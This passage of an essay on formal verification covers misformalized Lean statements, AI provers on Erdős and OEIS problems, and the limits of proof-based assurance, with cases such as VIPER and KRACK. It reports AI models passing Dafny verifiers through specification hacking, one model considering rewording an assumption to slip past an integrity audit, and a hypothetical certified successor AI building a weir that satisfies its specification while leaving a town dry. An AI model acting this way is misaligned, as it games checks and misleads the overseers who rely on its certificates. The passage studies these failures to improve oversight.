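A *misformalization* is a formal statement whose meaning differs from what its author intended. The best record of them comes from a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors. The collection contains 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open conjectures. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) counts 291 misformalizations that people have found and fixed there. It sorts them into three levels, according to where the fault arose, and six types.

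| Level | Type | What went wrong | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The formal version drops a condition or uses the wrong quantifier | 140 |
| Translation | Semantic | The writer overlooks how Lean defines a type or an operation | 103 |
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean reads the expression differently, for instance because of a misplaced bracket | 9 |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source omits a condition that experts take for granted | 23 |
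| Source | Reporting | The problem changed as people repeated it, usually through a typo | 15 |
| Source | Mathematical | The original contains a real error | 1 |

Of the 291 errors, 252 (87%) arose at the translation level, even though the person writing the Lean had an accurate and explicit statement to work from. One contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, and wrote that the coefficient of *x*^*i* must be odd for every *i*. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of *x*, and those above its highest power are zero, so the coefficients of 3*x* + 5 are 5, 3, 0, 0 and so on. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any theorem that began "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been vacuously true.

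The Lean version of a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green was false because it omitted an implicit convention. The problem concerns two sets *A* and *B* of whole numbers between 1 and *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 members. The question is whether some member of *A* plus some member of *B* must always be composite (not prime). Green meant this for large *N*, but the Lean version covered every *N* from 1 upwards. When *N* = 1, both sets can only be {1}, so the only sum is 2, which is prime. This refutes the formal statement but does not answer Green's question.

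The engineers at the reservoir made this kind of mistake. A level of 2 metres at the gauge means enough water for the town if the river flows freely past it, which they took for granted. Only 23 of the 291 recorded errors involved implicit conventions, but such errors may be more common than that because they are harder to find. Anyone who knows Lean can find a translation error by comparing two texts, whereas finding a missing convention requires knowing the subject well enough to notice what neither text mentions.

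The 291 errors don't give an error rate either, because they include only the errors people have found. An audit of 100 statements from the collection, none of them open problems, gives a better estimate. It found 14 unfaithful statements, reported as a minimum. Seven had shifted in meaning but were still at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Those three matter most to a parent, because a weak statement can let the wrong successor through. All 14 were in the collection's first frozen release, although the collection requires a reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics to approve every contribution.

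### Which statements a prover settles

DeepMind regularly runs its theorem prover AlphaProof on the collection, looking for proofs and disproofs. According to *Formal Conjectures*, people who inspect the results by hand mainly find misformalizations, which the maintainers then correct. Inspectors would mainly find misformalizations even if few of the statements were faulty, because a faulty one is often much easier to prove or disprove than the problem it came from.

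Suppose 100 out of 1,000 statements are misformalized, and a prover settles half of those and 3% of the 900 faithful ones. It then has results for 50 misformalized statements and 27 faithful ones, so 65% of its results are misleading. The 3% is realistic for hard problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 Erdős problems that Bloom had picked for difficulty and interest, with formal statements that Bloom had selected or reviewed. The best system resolved 3% of the problems and the others resolved none.

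Now suppose a stronger prover settles all 100 faulty statements and 30% of the sound ones. It has 100 misleading results and 270 good ones, so the misleading share falls to 27% while the number of misleading results doubles. The share matters to a mathematician deciding whether to believe the next announcement. A parent has more reason to care about the number, because it relies on one particular φ, and if that φ is faulty, the stronger prover has found the fault.

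### Forty-four conjectures with no faults found

Some collections do much better. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that drafts proofs with Gemini, checks them in Lean and can call on AlphaProof for individual steps. Gemini translated 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean, and the agent proved 44 that a manual review found "correctly formalized and previously unproven". Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, takes this to mean that a person reviewed all 44 results and found no misformalizations. It could also mean that 44 results were left after the review had removed others, in which case it gives no error rate.

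There are good reasons to expect few errors here. Adamczewski points out that conjectures about integer sequences mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, with no long chain of definitions to get wrong. Before the agent attempted a conjecture, Tsoukalas and colleagues also made it prove "test lemmas", which state that the formal definition produces the sequence's known first terms. If the formal version of the square numbers had begun 1, 4, 9 instead of the encyclopedia's 0, 1, 4, the lemmas would have failed. But the lemmas test only the definition of the sequence, so a conjecture about large *n* can still be written in Lean as a claim about every *n*, as Green's problem was, and pass them all.

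The good result also covers only the conjectures that the agent proved. Adamczewski thinks it likely that at least some of the 492 statements are misformalized, and that those are easier to resolve. General-purpose language models have since resolved many more of the statements. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 with a budget of $50 for each, and Adamczewski did not recheck the statements. A second proof checker rejected the model's submissions for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect.

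### When the answer depends on the reading

Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran their agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it resolved nine. Two of these problems depended on the meaning of "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. If the share among the numbers up to *N* approaches a limit as *N* grows, that limit is the set's natural density. If the share instead keeps swinging between, say, a tenth and a third, the set has a lower density of a tenth, an upper density of a third and no natural density.

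Part (i) of problem 741 asks whether every set whose sums of two members have positive density can be split into two parts that each have the same property. The agent first read "density" as natural density and proved that the answer is no. After the wording changed to "upper density", it proved that the answer is yes. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the question is still open for lower density. The proofs are correct, but anyone who had seen only the first would have the opposite answer to the one now on the site. Adamczewski and Bloom count four of the seven problems behind the nine results as unambiguously resolved.

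It helps to be able to ask whoever posed a problem what they meant. The agent also worked on Green's problem 57, which asks whether two particular spaces of functions are the same, and solved it for real-valued functions. Green then explained that he had intended the problem for complex-valued functions. The researchers found a likely counterexample numerically, and the agent proved that it settles the version Green meant.

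### What the AI proved about Erdős problem 124

On 30 November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, had solved Erdős problem 124 on its own, with a proof in Lean. The problem had been open for nearly thirty years. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion Nguyễn started on a forum for Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wanted somebody to confirm the formal statement before people got excited, because something seemed wrong with it. Bloom replied a few hours later that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked, but that this question was the easier of two versions of the problem. *Formal Conjectures*, the source of the Lean statement, adds that the statement had at first contained an extra hypothesis by mistake.

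These accounts fit together once the three statements involved are kept apart:

- The hard version appeared in a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. As far as Bloom could tell, Aristotle's proof has no bearing on it.
- Erdős posed the easy version alone, in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997.
- The Lean statement was the easy version with the extra hypothesis.

An unintended hypothesis weakens a theorem by limiting it to cases where the hypothesis holds. The easy version has the form "if *p*, then *c*", while the Lean statement has the form "if *p* and *q*, then *c*". A proof of the Lean statement would normally leave open the cases where *q* is false. But Aristotle's proof never used *q*, so the same steps prove "if *p*, then *c*" and solve the easy version despite the faulty formal statement. Lean's check did not guarantee this, since it would also have accepted a proof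 that relied on *q*.

It is harder to say whether Aristotle solved the problem that Erdős intended. Bloom thought it possible that Erdős had the hard version in mind in 1997 and wrote it down wrongly. But the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it and that Erdős thought the easy version was open. More careful formalization in Lean could not settle which version he intended.

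A good formal statement can also be useful to people who did not write it. When an AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, appeared in July 2026, the collection already contained a Lean statement of the conjecture. A formal disproof of that statement confirmed the counterexample. Since the statement was written before the counterexample was found, nobody could suspect that someone had shaped it to fit.

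### Programs that satisfy a weak contract

Programs come closer to the reservoir than theorems do, because many different programs can satisfy the same contract and a search can choose among them. For an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small open language model to write verified programs in Dafny. Each task gave the model a formal contract and an empty program to fill in. The model wrote eight candidates, the Dafny verifier scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

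After nearly 200,000 calls to the verifier, the average reward on tasks outside the training set had risen from 2.2% to a peak of 58.1%. Programs that compiled but failed verification still earned part of the reward, so these figures are not the share of programs that verified. Tan then read the logged outputs for five of these tasks. The verified programs were mostly very short, and they grew more alike as training went on.

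One task was a packing puzzle. In Dafny, a line that starts with "ensures" states what must be true when the program finishes. The contract's only such line, and the whole of the model's program, were:

```
ensures result >= 0      // all that the contract demands

result := 0;             // all that the program does
```

The program answers 0 to every puzzle. Zero is not negative, so the verifier was right to accept it, but the program doesn't solve the puzzle. Similarly, lean-zip's theorem would have allowed a compressor that does nothing.

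A second task asked for the area of a farm that remains after some land is lost. Its contract contained a function that already computed the answer:

```
// supplied with the task
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
{ a * b - a - b + 1 }

// the contract
ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)

// the model's program
result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
```

Tan calls both cases *specification hacking*, which means passing a verifier by exploiting a weak formal statement without doing the intended task. The second program would still give a farmer the right area, since the formula is correct and equals (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1), but it defeated Tan's purpose of teaching the model to work out programs for itself. The packing program, the only one of the two that resembles the weir, would give its user a wrong answer along with a valid proof. Tan also saw a milder habit, in which the model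 settled on templates that compiled but didn't verify, and earned the partial reward.

A search can exploit a weak contract without the model noticing the weakness or planning to use it. A long, genuine attempt to solve the packing puzzle can fail because of a syntax error or a faulty proof, but a program that returns 0 always verifies under the puzzle's weak contract. If one of the eight candidates returns 0, it will often score best, and training will make the model produce more like it.

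### What the filtered tasks can and cannot measure

Tan next tried to remove the faulty tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each task from 0 to 3 on how faithfully its contract matched the description, how much of the solution the contract gave away, and how difficult the task was. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. On this set, the held-out reward rose from 0.3% to a peak of 24.7%, then fell to 9.7% by the end of training.

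The difference between 58.1 and 24.7 is not a reliable measure of hacking, because several things changed at once. The filter also removed the easiest tasks, which a model would have solved most often without hacking. The new set came from a wider benchmark than the first, and the model had to give its answers in a different format. The first run's tasks do seem to have been unusually poor, since only 196 of the 677 tasks from the same source (29%) passed the filter, compared with 58% of the rest. But the filter may have rejected some of them for being too easy rather than for having weak contracts.

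Five logged tasks also can't show what share of the 58.1% came from hacking. The thesis is good evidence that training against a verifier can produce certified programs that don't do their job, and it shows in detail how this happens, but it doesn't establish how often. A larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and try again made more lasting progress on the filtered tasks. By the end of its training, its programs verified on 31.1% of them within four attempts, up from 5.4%.

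### Auditing the statement and the proof

A model can also cheat a verifier more directly, by changing the contract or by inserting an instruction that tells the verifier to assume what it should prove. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, guard against both with what they call an integrity audit. One half extracts the contract from the submitted program and compares it, clause by clause, with the original. The other half looks for unchecked assumptions, added axioms and similar devices. The training reward ranks submissions as follows:

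| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with the contract and the proof intact | 2 to 3 |
| An honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified only because the model altered the contract | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

The audit works well against the cheating it looks for. Early in training on DafnyBench, a set of human-written Dafny programs, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model. For the largest model, failures fell almost to zero. In one logged episode, the contract was impossible to satisfy. The model recognized this and filled the hole with an unchecked assumption. The verifier reported that everything was proved, but the audit replaced the full reward with a penalty. On its next turn, the model considered whether an assumption in different words would pass. This is a small example of the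 nearest unblocked strategy, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the effectiveness of their list of forbidden devices depends on how completely it covers the language.

The audit would do nothing about Tan's packing program, however. For a program-writing task, the score of an unpenalised submission is

*s* = Ω + 2 × [verified],

where Ω (omega) is the weighted share of the contract's proof obligations that the verifier could establish, and [verified] is 1 if the whole program verifies and 0 if not. The program that returns 0 leaves the contract alone, so it passes the comparison. It assumes nothing, so it passes the search for assumptions. It meets every obligation, so Ω = 1 and *s* = 3, the highest score there is. A program that really solved the puzzle would also score 3.

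A stricter audit of the same kind would not change this, because both halves compare the submission with φ as given, and the packing program violates a requirement that φ leaves out. To catch the violation, the audit would need an independent source of information about what the puzzle was for, such as a set of worked examples. Ma and colleagues set out to stop models from changing the problem, and they largely succeeded. But their rates of verified programs (93.5% on DafnyBench after training, up from 66.1%) don't measure whether the original contracts require enough.

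One of their experiments seems to address it. The model had to fix a reported fault in a real Python project and also write a small verified program that captures the behaviour the fix requires. After training, 88.1% of the verified programs passed with their contracts intact, but only 72.5% of the fixes passed the project's own hidden tests. The difference isn't a reliable measure of weak contracts, because the proofs and the tests covered separate pieces of code. A model could write a perfect small program and contract and still make a mistake in the project.

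Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, is the mathematical equivalent of this audit. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that it accepts a proof only if the theorem is identical to a trusted copy, every definition behind it is unchanged, and the proof uses nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It would have rejected the short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which added an axiom. It cannot check whether the trusted copy is faithful to the intended theorem, so Bloom had to check that for *FrontierMath Erdős*.

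Neither tool helps if the searching system also writes the statement, because there is no trusted copy to compare it with. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) have AI agents write formal descriptions of existing software and use them to find bugs. They warn that an agent rewarded for matching recorded runs of the software may weaken the required properties or distort the description to fit those runs. A parent would face the same problem if it let the successor write φ or the model of the river that the proof depends on.

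### How far the results carry over to a successor

The programming results carry over best to the dam example. Tan's model was under pressure to satisfy a contract with as little effort as possible. So is the successor at the dam, and the weir is the easiest way to keep the gauge at 2 metres. The company's gate already does everything an integrity audit does, since the engineers wrote φ themselves and check the whole proof. The weir still passes because it satisfies φ as written, and the packing program would pass an audit for the same reason.

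In Tan's experiment, though, the reward came only from the verifier, so it shows what happens when φ is the only selection criterion. It is weaker evidence about models whose developers have trained them to cheat rarely.

No error rate from mathematics applies to φ. The rates range from 50 mismatches among 63 correct answers to none among 44, depending on how people wrote the statements and what they were about. The company has only one φ and could work on it for months, giving it far more attention than most Erdős problems get when people formalize them. But reviewers have missed errors even in statements about whole numbers, which are among the easiest things to describe exactly. The engineers have no accepted definition of "enough water for the town" to copy into Lean.

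A prover also has less to gain from a faulty statement than a successor does, because it settles each statement only once, while a successor can exploit a fault in φ every day.

The most worrying difference is how people discover the error. Mathematicians become suspicious when a problem that has stood for decades is solved in a few lines, and they can see the trick when they read the proof, such as a set with one member or a definition that nothing satisfies. Until then, the error has only wasted their time. The engineers expect a proof that the level never drops below 2 metres, so getting one doesn't surprise them. The proof need not mention a weir, and the successor may not have thought of one yet. The engineers could read every line, find nothing wrong, and discover the gap only when somebody inspects the river.

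## Whether certification makes the failure worse

Whether anybody inspects the river may itself depend on the certificate. *False assurance* is more confidence than a certificate warrants, especially when it leads people to relax other safeguards. The argument that certification makes matters worse combines four claims:

1. People overrate what a proof establishes.
2. They then monitor the system less, or let it do more.
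3. The violations that remain are harder to see, because any monitor built on φ reports compliance.
4. People choose φ because they can prove it, not because it is faithful to the intent.

Even if all four claims are true, the town may still be better off with the certificate, since it also prevents some violations. Engineers have sold, attacked and tested verified systems since the 1980s, so there is a record to check each claim against.

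### VIPER and the word "verified"

In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a research station of the British Ministry of Defence, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses in which a fault could kill people, such as civil aviation and nuclear power. Its designers described the chip at four levels, from a top level that defined what each instruction does to a bottom level that listed the individual logic gates. A complete proof would have shown that the gates carry out the instructions as the top level defines them.

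Advertisers wrote as if that proof existed. The same sentence, presenting VIPER as the first commercially available microprocessor with a proof that the chip conforms to its specification, appeared in material from Charter Technologies, which marketed development tools for the chip, and on a registration form for the establishment's own VIPER symposium. Another advertisement extended the claim to the gate level. Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge, who had carried out the machine-checked proofs, objected in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that, to Cohn's knowledge, nobody had formally proved anything at or near that level.

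NASA later commissioned a review of the evidence. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, found this:

| Link between levels | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Top level to "major state" level | A complete machine-checked proof |
| Top level to "block" level | An unfinished machine-checked analysis, whose results the designers inspected by eye |
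| Block level to gates | Simulation of more than 6,000 test patterns, which nobody had proved to cover every case |

They called the claims of formal verification "unfounded". Cohn explained that even the complete proof established little, because the top two levels used the same symbol for the chip's arithmetic unit, so the proof never had to establish what the unit does. The descriptions also contained errors. In one, the check for illegal instructions examined the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. The chips did not have these errors because the manufacturers had worked from different documents, which also made a proof about the descriptions weak evidence about the chips.

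The people closest to the proof acknowledged its limits. Cohn warned that the word "verified" must not give "a false sense of security", and guessed that a chip verified only at such an abstract level was not yet significantly safer in very hazardous systems than any other design. John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, conceded in a foreword to the NASA review that nobody can strictly claim a proof of a physical device. The theorem listed its assumptions as conditions, but the advertisements omitted them. In June 1991 the MP Tam Dalyell raised the dispute in Parliament, asking the defence secretary for a further statement on the consequences of the ministry's announcements about the chip's reliability. A minister replied that he had nothing to add to his answer of 23 May (Hansard 1991).

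So the claim that people overrate proofs is well supported for those who read a summary instead of the theorem. At the power company, the engineers know that their proof is about the water level at G. The directors, who set the budget for inspections, may have heard only that the new system is provably safe.

### KRACK and the condition nobody proved

Specialists can also overrate proofs, particularly when several sound results seem to prove more together than they do. WPA2 is a protocol that protects Wi-Fi networks. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, known as the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh secret key. The laptop then encrypts each packet using the key and a *nonce*, a number that must never repeat while the same key is in use.

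Cryptographers had proved two things about this, both of which *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes. A proof from 2005 showed that the handshake produces a strong secret key even when an attacker tampers with messages and replays them. Separate proofs covered the encryption. In outline, the results were:

- Handshake: the attacker does not learn the key.
- Encryption: if the attacker does not know the key and no nonce repeats, the attacker cannot read the data.

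The handshake proof supplies the first condition of the encryption result, but neither proof supplies the second. In the KRACK attack of 2017, the attacker replays one of the handshake messages. The laptop responds by installing the same key again and setting its nonce back to the starting value. Under WPA2's ciphers, the same key and nonce always generate the same stream of bits, *k*, with which the laptop scrambles its data. Writing ⊕ for the operation that compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, the attacker can combine two scrambled messages *m*₁ and *m*₂ that used the same stream:

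(*m*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂.

The stream cancels out, so an attacker who can guess one message, such as a standard web request, can read the other without knowing the key.

Vanhoef points out in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, which describes his work with Frank Piessens, that the attacks do not violate the properties proved for the handshake. The key that the two sides negotiate stays secret. But the attack made some Linux and Android devices install an all-zero key and stop using the negotiated one, apparently because a remark in the Wi-Fi standard suggested clearing the key from memory after installing it. At the time, 31.2% of Android devices were vulnerable to this version of the attack.

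KRACK is the closest historical counterpart to the weir example. The proved statement held, but the protocol failed at its purpose, and someone found that gap by looking for it. In KRACK, an outside attacker did the looking, whereas at the dam it is the successor, the certified system itself.

### Properties that happen to be provable

One reason for the gap in the WPA2 proofs is that the whole protocol is very hard to model, so earlier researchers proved the parts they could. The standard runs to more than three thousand pages, and its mechanisms interact in ways that make them hard to reason about separately. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presents the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK. The model exhibits the attack unless it includes the countermeasures, in which case the paper proves that the key stays secret and the handshake authenticates both sides.

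VIPER gives clearer evidence, because its designers explained why they left some behaviours out of its top-level specification. The chip halts when memory takes too long to respond, to protect whatever it controls, and an operator can reset it from outside. The specification covers neither behaviour. Brock and Hunt report that describing a memory time-out would have required a notion of time and an unpredictable input, and that the designers did not feel confident going beyond a simpler method. The specification therefore omitted several features that made VIPER attractive for dangerous work.

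Verified distributed systems, which keep copies of data on several machines so that the service survives if one fails, show the same tendency. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined the research systems IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The developers of Verdi and Chapar set out to prove that the servers give correct answers, but not that they keep answering, which is the main purpose of such a system. Fonseca and colleagues found 11 bugs in the thin layer of unverified code that connects these two systems to the network and disk, and nine of them made servers crash or hang. IronFleet's developers also aimed to prove that their system makes progress, and it had no bugs of this kind, though that may be because it also had the least unverified code.

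People who verify systems may care about the intent even when they can't prove that a system meets it, and they can prove more as methods improve. Brock and Hunt compare VIPER with a processor called the FM8502, whose specification covered resets and slow memory using an "oracle", an extra input that stands for whatever the outside world might do. AI provers now remove much of the effort of proof, and with it one excuse for settling for a weak φ. They can't remove the other excuse, which is that engineers don't always know how to state what they want. Lean-zip's theorem leaves out compression for that reason.

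### Whether people stop looking

*Risk compensation* is the tendency of people who feel better protected to take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car-safety rules had failed to reduce road deaths, because drivers in safer cars drove less carefully and killed more pedestrians. Most later research found that less careful driving cancels only part of the safety benefit. If the same is true of the company, the certificate still leaves the town better off. Comparing the town to Peltzman's pedestrians is more worrying, because the company would save money by sending fewer inspectors and the town would bear the risk.

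Critics make a related complaint about safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. This is good evidence that a document meant to test confidence can merely record it, but weaker evidence that the document caused the confidence, which existed before anyone wrote it. It is also harder for an author's confidence to hide a gap in a machine-checked proof, because the checker rejects any proof with a missing step. However, the checker does not test whether the proof's assumptions are true or whether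 the wording of φ matches the intent.

The KRACK paper raised the worry that proofs might make people complacent and discourage later audits. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by Galois, a company that practises formal verification, partly agrees. It compares proving software correct to smoothing the bubbles out from under an adhesive sheet. Once one corner is smooth, the next person should work elsewhere, so a proof should discourage further work on the area it covers. The danger arises when it is unclear what the proof covers. Galois admits that researchers are tempted to announce they have "proved this protocol secure" because the precise result sounds dull.

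Twelve years passed between the handshake proof and KRACK, but it is hard to know how much of that delay the proof caused. Galois notes that the Wi-Fi standard was also kept behind a paywall by the body responsible for it, which deterred the researchers most likely to examine it. Plenty of unverified software contains undiscovered flaws for just as long.

Elsewhere, proofs have attracted scrutiny. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. The tool found more than 325 bugs, and every compiler tested, including the verified compiler CompCert, turned some valid programs into code that gave wrong answers. The researchers tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found six such errors in its front end, which the proof did not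 then cover. They found none in its verified optimisation passes, although every other compiler they tested had bugs at that stage.

CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. Another problem arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor did not limit the size of a number in one kind of instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an invalid instruction, but the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it. The assembler was unverified but still caught a fault in the verified program's assumptions, which is a good reason to keep unverified safeguards.

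Fonseca and colleagues also searched for more than eight months for errors in how the three verified systems they studied implemented the main protocols. They found none, whereas a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems contained 12. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users to report faults. Still, such protocols are notoriously hard to implement, so finding no errors in such a long search is impressive. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. A verified component fails in a property its developers meant to prove only if the program contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains another that happens to hide it.

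Critics can also examine a written specification for mistakes. Because VIPER had a written top-level specification, Brock and Hunt could point out that it omitted resets. Yang and colleagues note that ordinary compilers often have no precise statement of what their optimisations must preserve, so nobody can check the optimisations against one. If the engineers publish φ, a resident of the town might ask why it refers to the gauge.

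The people who kept looking for problems had reasons to. Academics publish papers about the bugs they find, and VIPER's designers expected the hardware to break down regardless of what they proved. Kershaw wrote that they had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into the correctness of the design. The power company has an incentive to stop looking. But even if it stays vigilant, the certificate increases the successor's power, because under approval by proof the certificate is the company's reason for handing over the dam.

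### What the gauge alarm can still detect

Suppose the company considers 100 possible successors. Without a certificate, ten of them would deprive the town of water, eight by letting the river run low and two by building a weir. An alarm on the gauge catches only the eight. If the company instead demands a certificate, and the eight behave honestly as a result, the two that build a weir would still deprive the town of water.

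The alarm now misses all the violations instead of a fifth of them, but the number it misses is still two. In this example, then, the certificate hasn't hidden any additional violations, but it has made the alarm useless as further evidence. For an uncertified successor, a quiet alarm reduces the chance of a violation from 10% to 2 in 92, or about 2.2%. For a certified one, the chance is 2% whether or not anybody looks at the alarm, since it would be quiet in any case. Managers who see a valid certificate and a quiet alarm may think they have two independent reasons for confidence when the certificate is the only one.

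The example also assumes that the eight successors turn honest once φ forbids a low river, which is doubtful. At the prices given earlier, holding the water back earned the most and the weir came second. A successor that cares only about revenue therefore holds the water back and sets off the alarm if it is uncertified, but builds the weir if it is certified. If all eight make that switch, ten successors still leave the town dry, and the gauge, which used to detect eight of them, detects none.

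This is the most serious version of the false-assurance argument, because the harm can occur even if nobody misreads the theorem or neglects an inspection. The certificate itself steers the search away from a violation that people would have noticed. This also limits how much CompCert should reassure the company. Ruling out a bug in a compiler's optimisation passes doesn't cause the compiler to search for another way to fail, but a system that searches for the most profitable permitted plan will look for a way around the constraint, as the language model that learned specification hacking did under a much weaker incentive.

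Faults in a formal statement also tend to trigger no warning. For example, IronFleet's servers recognise repeated requests and carry out each one only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to disable this, and the result still passed verification because the specification did not require the behaviour. A counter built on the altered system could go up twice when a user asked it to go up once. IronFleet's developers did not accept that this was a bug, because they held that their standard of correctness does not include carrying out each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code to make that clear. Whichever side is right, two groups of experts had read the same guarantee differently, and the verifier could not have alerted either of them.

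A second specification fault was in an example program for Chapar. The program was meant to check that anyone who sees a post about a new photo can also see the photo. By mistake, it checked again for the post it had just found, so the check could never fail. Neither fault made a server crash or return a wrong answer at the time. Most of the bugs in the unverified network and disk code were easier to notice because they stopped the servers.

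An alarm based on φ is therefore useful to the company only as a check on the model and the trusted base, alongside a separate measure of the water that reaches the town.

### Dickson and Omohundro on what proofs can assure

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Provably Safe Systems*, and Andrew Dickson have argued at length about how much a certificate reduces the risk. Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near future. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other four-fifths.

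Dickson also asked how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one in the proof. Its wiring might differ from the design or contain a back door. Someone would have to take it apart to find out, and keep checking afterwards. If that is right, a company that cuts inspections because it has a certificate has misunderstood what the certificate covers.

Omohundro replied that engineers already get reliable results from imperfect models. There are around five million bridges, some centuries old, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. People could write the rules for safe bridges in Lean and require an AI's design to come with a proof that it follows them. Anyone could then check the design without trusting an expert who might be incompetent or corrupt. Omohundro considers testing insufficient because attackers look for the unusual cases that tests miss.

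A reader pointed out that the rules in the bridge example work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. An engineer who wanted it to fall could obey every rule by exploiting cases where following the rules doesn't keep the bridge up. Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary, but took this as a reason for stronger proofs, which would cover every attack open to a specified class of adversaries. Such proofs help only if they establish that the bridge will stay up. A proof that the design follows the rules would also hold for the saboteur's bridge, and the weir example shows that a designer who is merely indifferent to the aim can produce the same result.

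The two sides were closer on some points than they first appeared. Another participant complained that Dickson had attacked a stronger proposal than the one on offer. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. Omohundro explained that the aim was mainly to protect software, hardware and other infrastructure from attack by AI, and accepted that proofs can't prevent physical failures, only help to limit their likelihood and damage. That is a much more modest claim than the one in *Provably Safe Systems*, which calls proof the only path to guaranteed control. Readers who saw only the stronger phrase could understandably expect more, as could VIPER's customers.

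One contributor who supports proof-carrying code drew a distinction that seems right. A program can come with a proof that it never writes outside its own memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. Nobody knows how to state, let alone prove, that a program will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's database through a series of ordinary requests. In the first case, people want something to be true of the program itself, so φ can match the intent closely. In the second, they want no harm to occur anywhere else, and a promise not to hurt a town is much more like the second case.

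### The break-even point

Let *p*₀ be the chance of a violation without a certificate and *p*₁ the chance with one. Let *E*₀ and *E*₁ be the exposure in each case, meaning the harm that a violation would do before somebody stopped it. The expected harm is the chance multiplied by the exposure, so the certificate does net harm when

*p*₁*E*₁ > *p*₀*E*₀, or equivalently *E*₁/*E*₀ > *p*₀/*p*₁.

If a certificate cuts the chance of a violation from 10% to 2%, then *p*₀/*p*₁ = 5, and the certificate does net harm only if exposure grows more than fivefold. Exposure depends on how long a violation lasts and how many people it affects. In the table, if a successor builds a weir, it builds it just after an inspection, and the town stays dry until the next one.

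| Arrangement | Chance of a weir | Dry days if it happens | Towns affected | Expected dry days, all towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate, weekly inspections | 10% | 7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Certificate, weekly inspections | 2% | 7 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Certificate, inspections every five weeks | 2% | 35 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Certificate, inspections every three weeks | 2% | 21 | 2 | 0.84 |

If the company changes nothing else, the certificate prevents four-fifths of the expected harm. The last row shows how easily the company can lose that benefit by inspecting a third as often and putting a second town under the same successor. Each change may seem reasonable, but together they multiply exposure by six.

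In this calculation, relaxing safeguards leaves the town worse off only if the company also overrates the certificate or cares less about the town than it did before. Suppose the company compensates completely for the lower risk, relaxing safeguards until the expected harm, by its own estimate, is back where it started. If it correctly believes that the chance is now 2%, it lets exposure grow fivefold, which cancels the benefit but leaves the town no worse off than before. If it believes the chance is 0.5%, it lets exposure grow twentyfold, and the true expected harm is four times what it was. In general, if the company believes the chance is *b*, the expected harm is multiplied by *p*₁/*b*.

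The most important thing the calculation leaves out is irreversible harm. Suppose the townspeople move away for good after 30 days without water. With weekly inspections and no certificate, a weir never lasts that long. With a certificate and an inspection every five weeks, the expected number of dry days is still 0.70, but there is now a chance of up to 2% that the townspeople leave for good. The average can be the same for a hundred short failures as for one long one, but people can repair φ after a short failure and may not get the chance after a long one.

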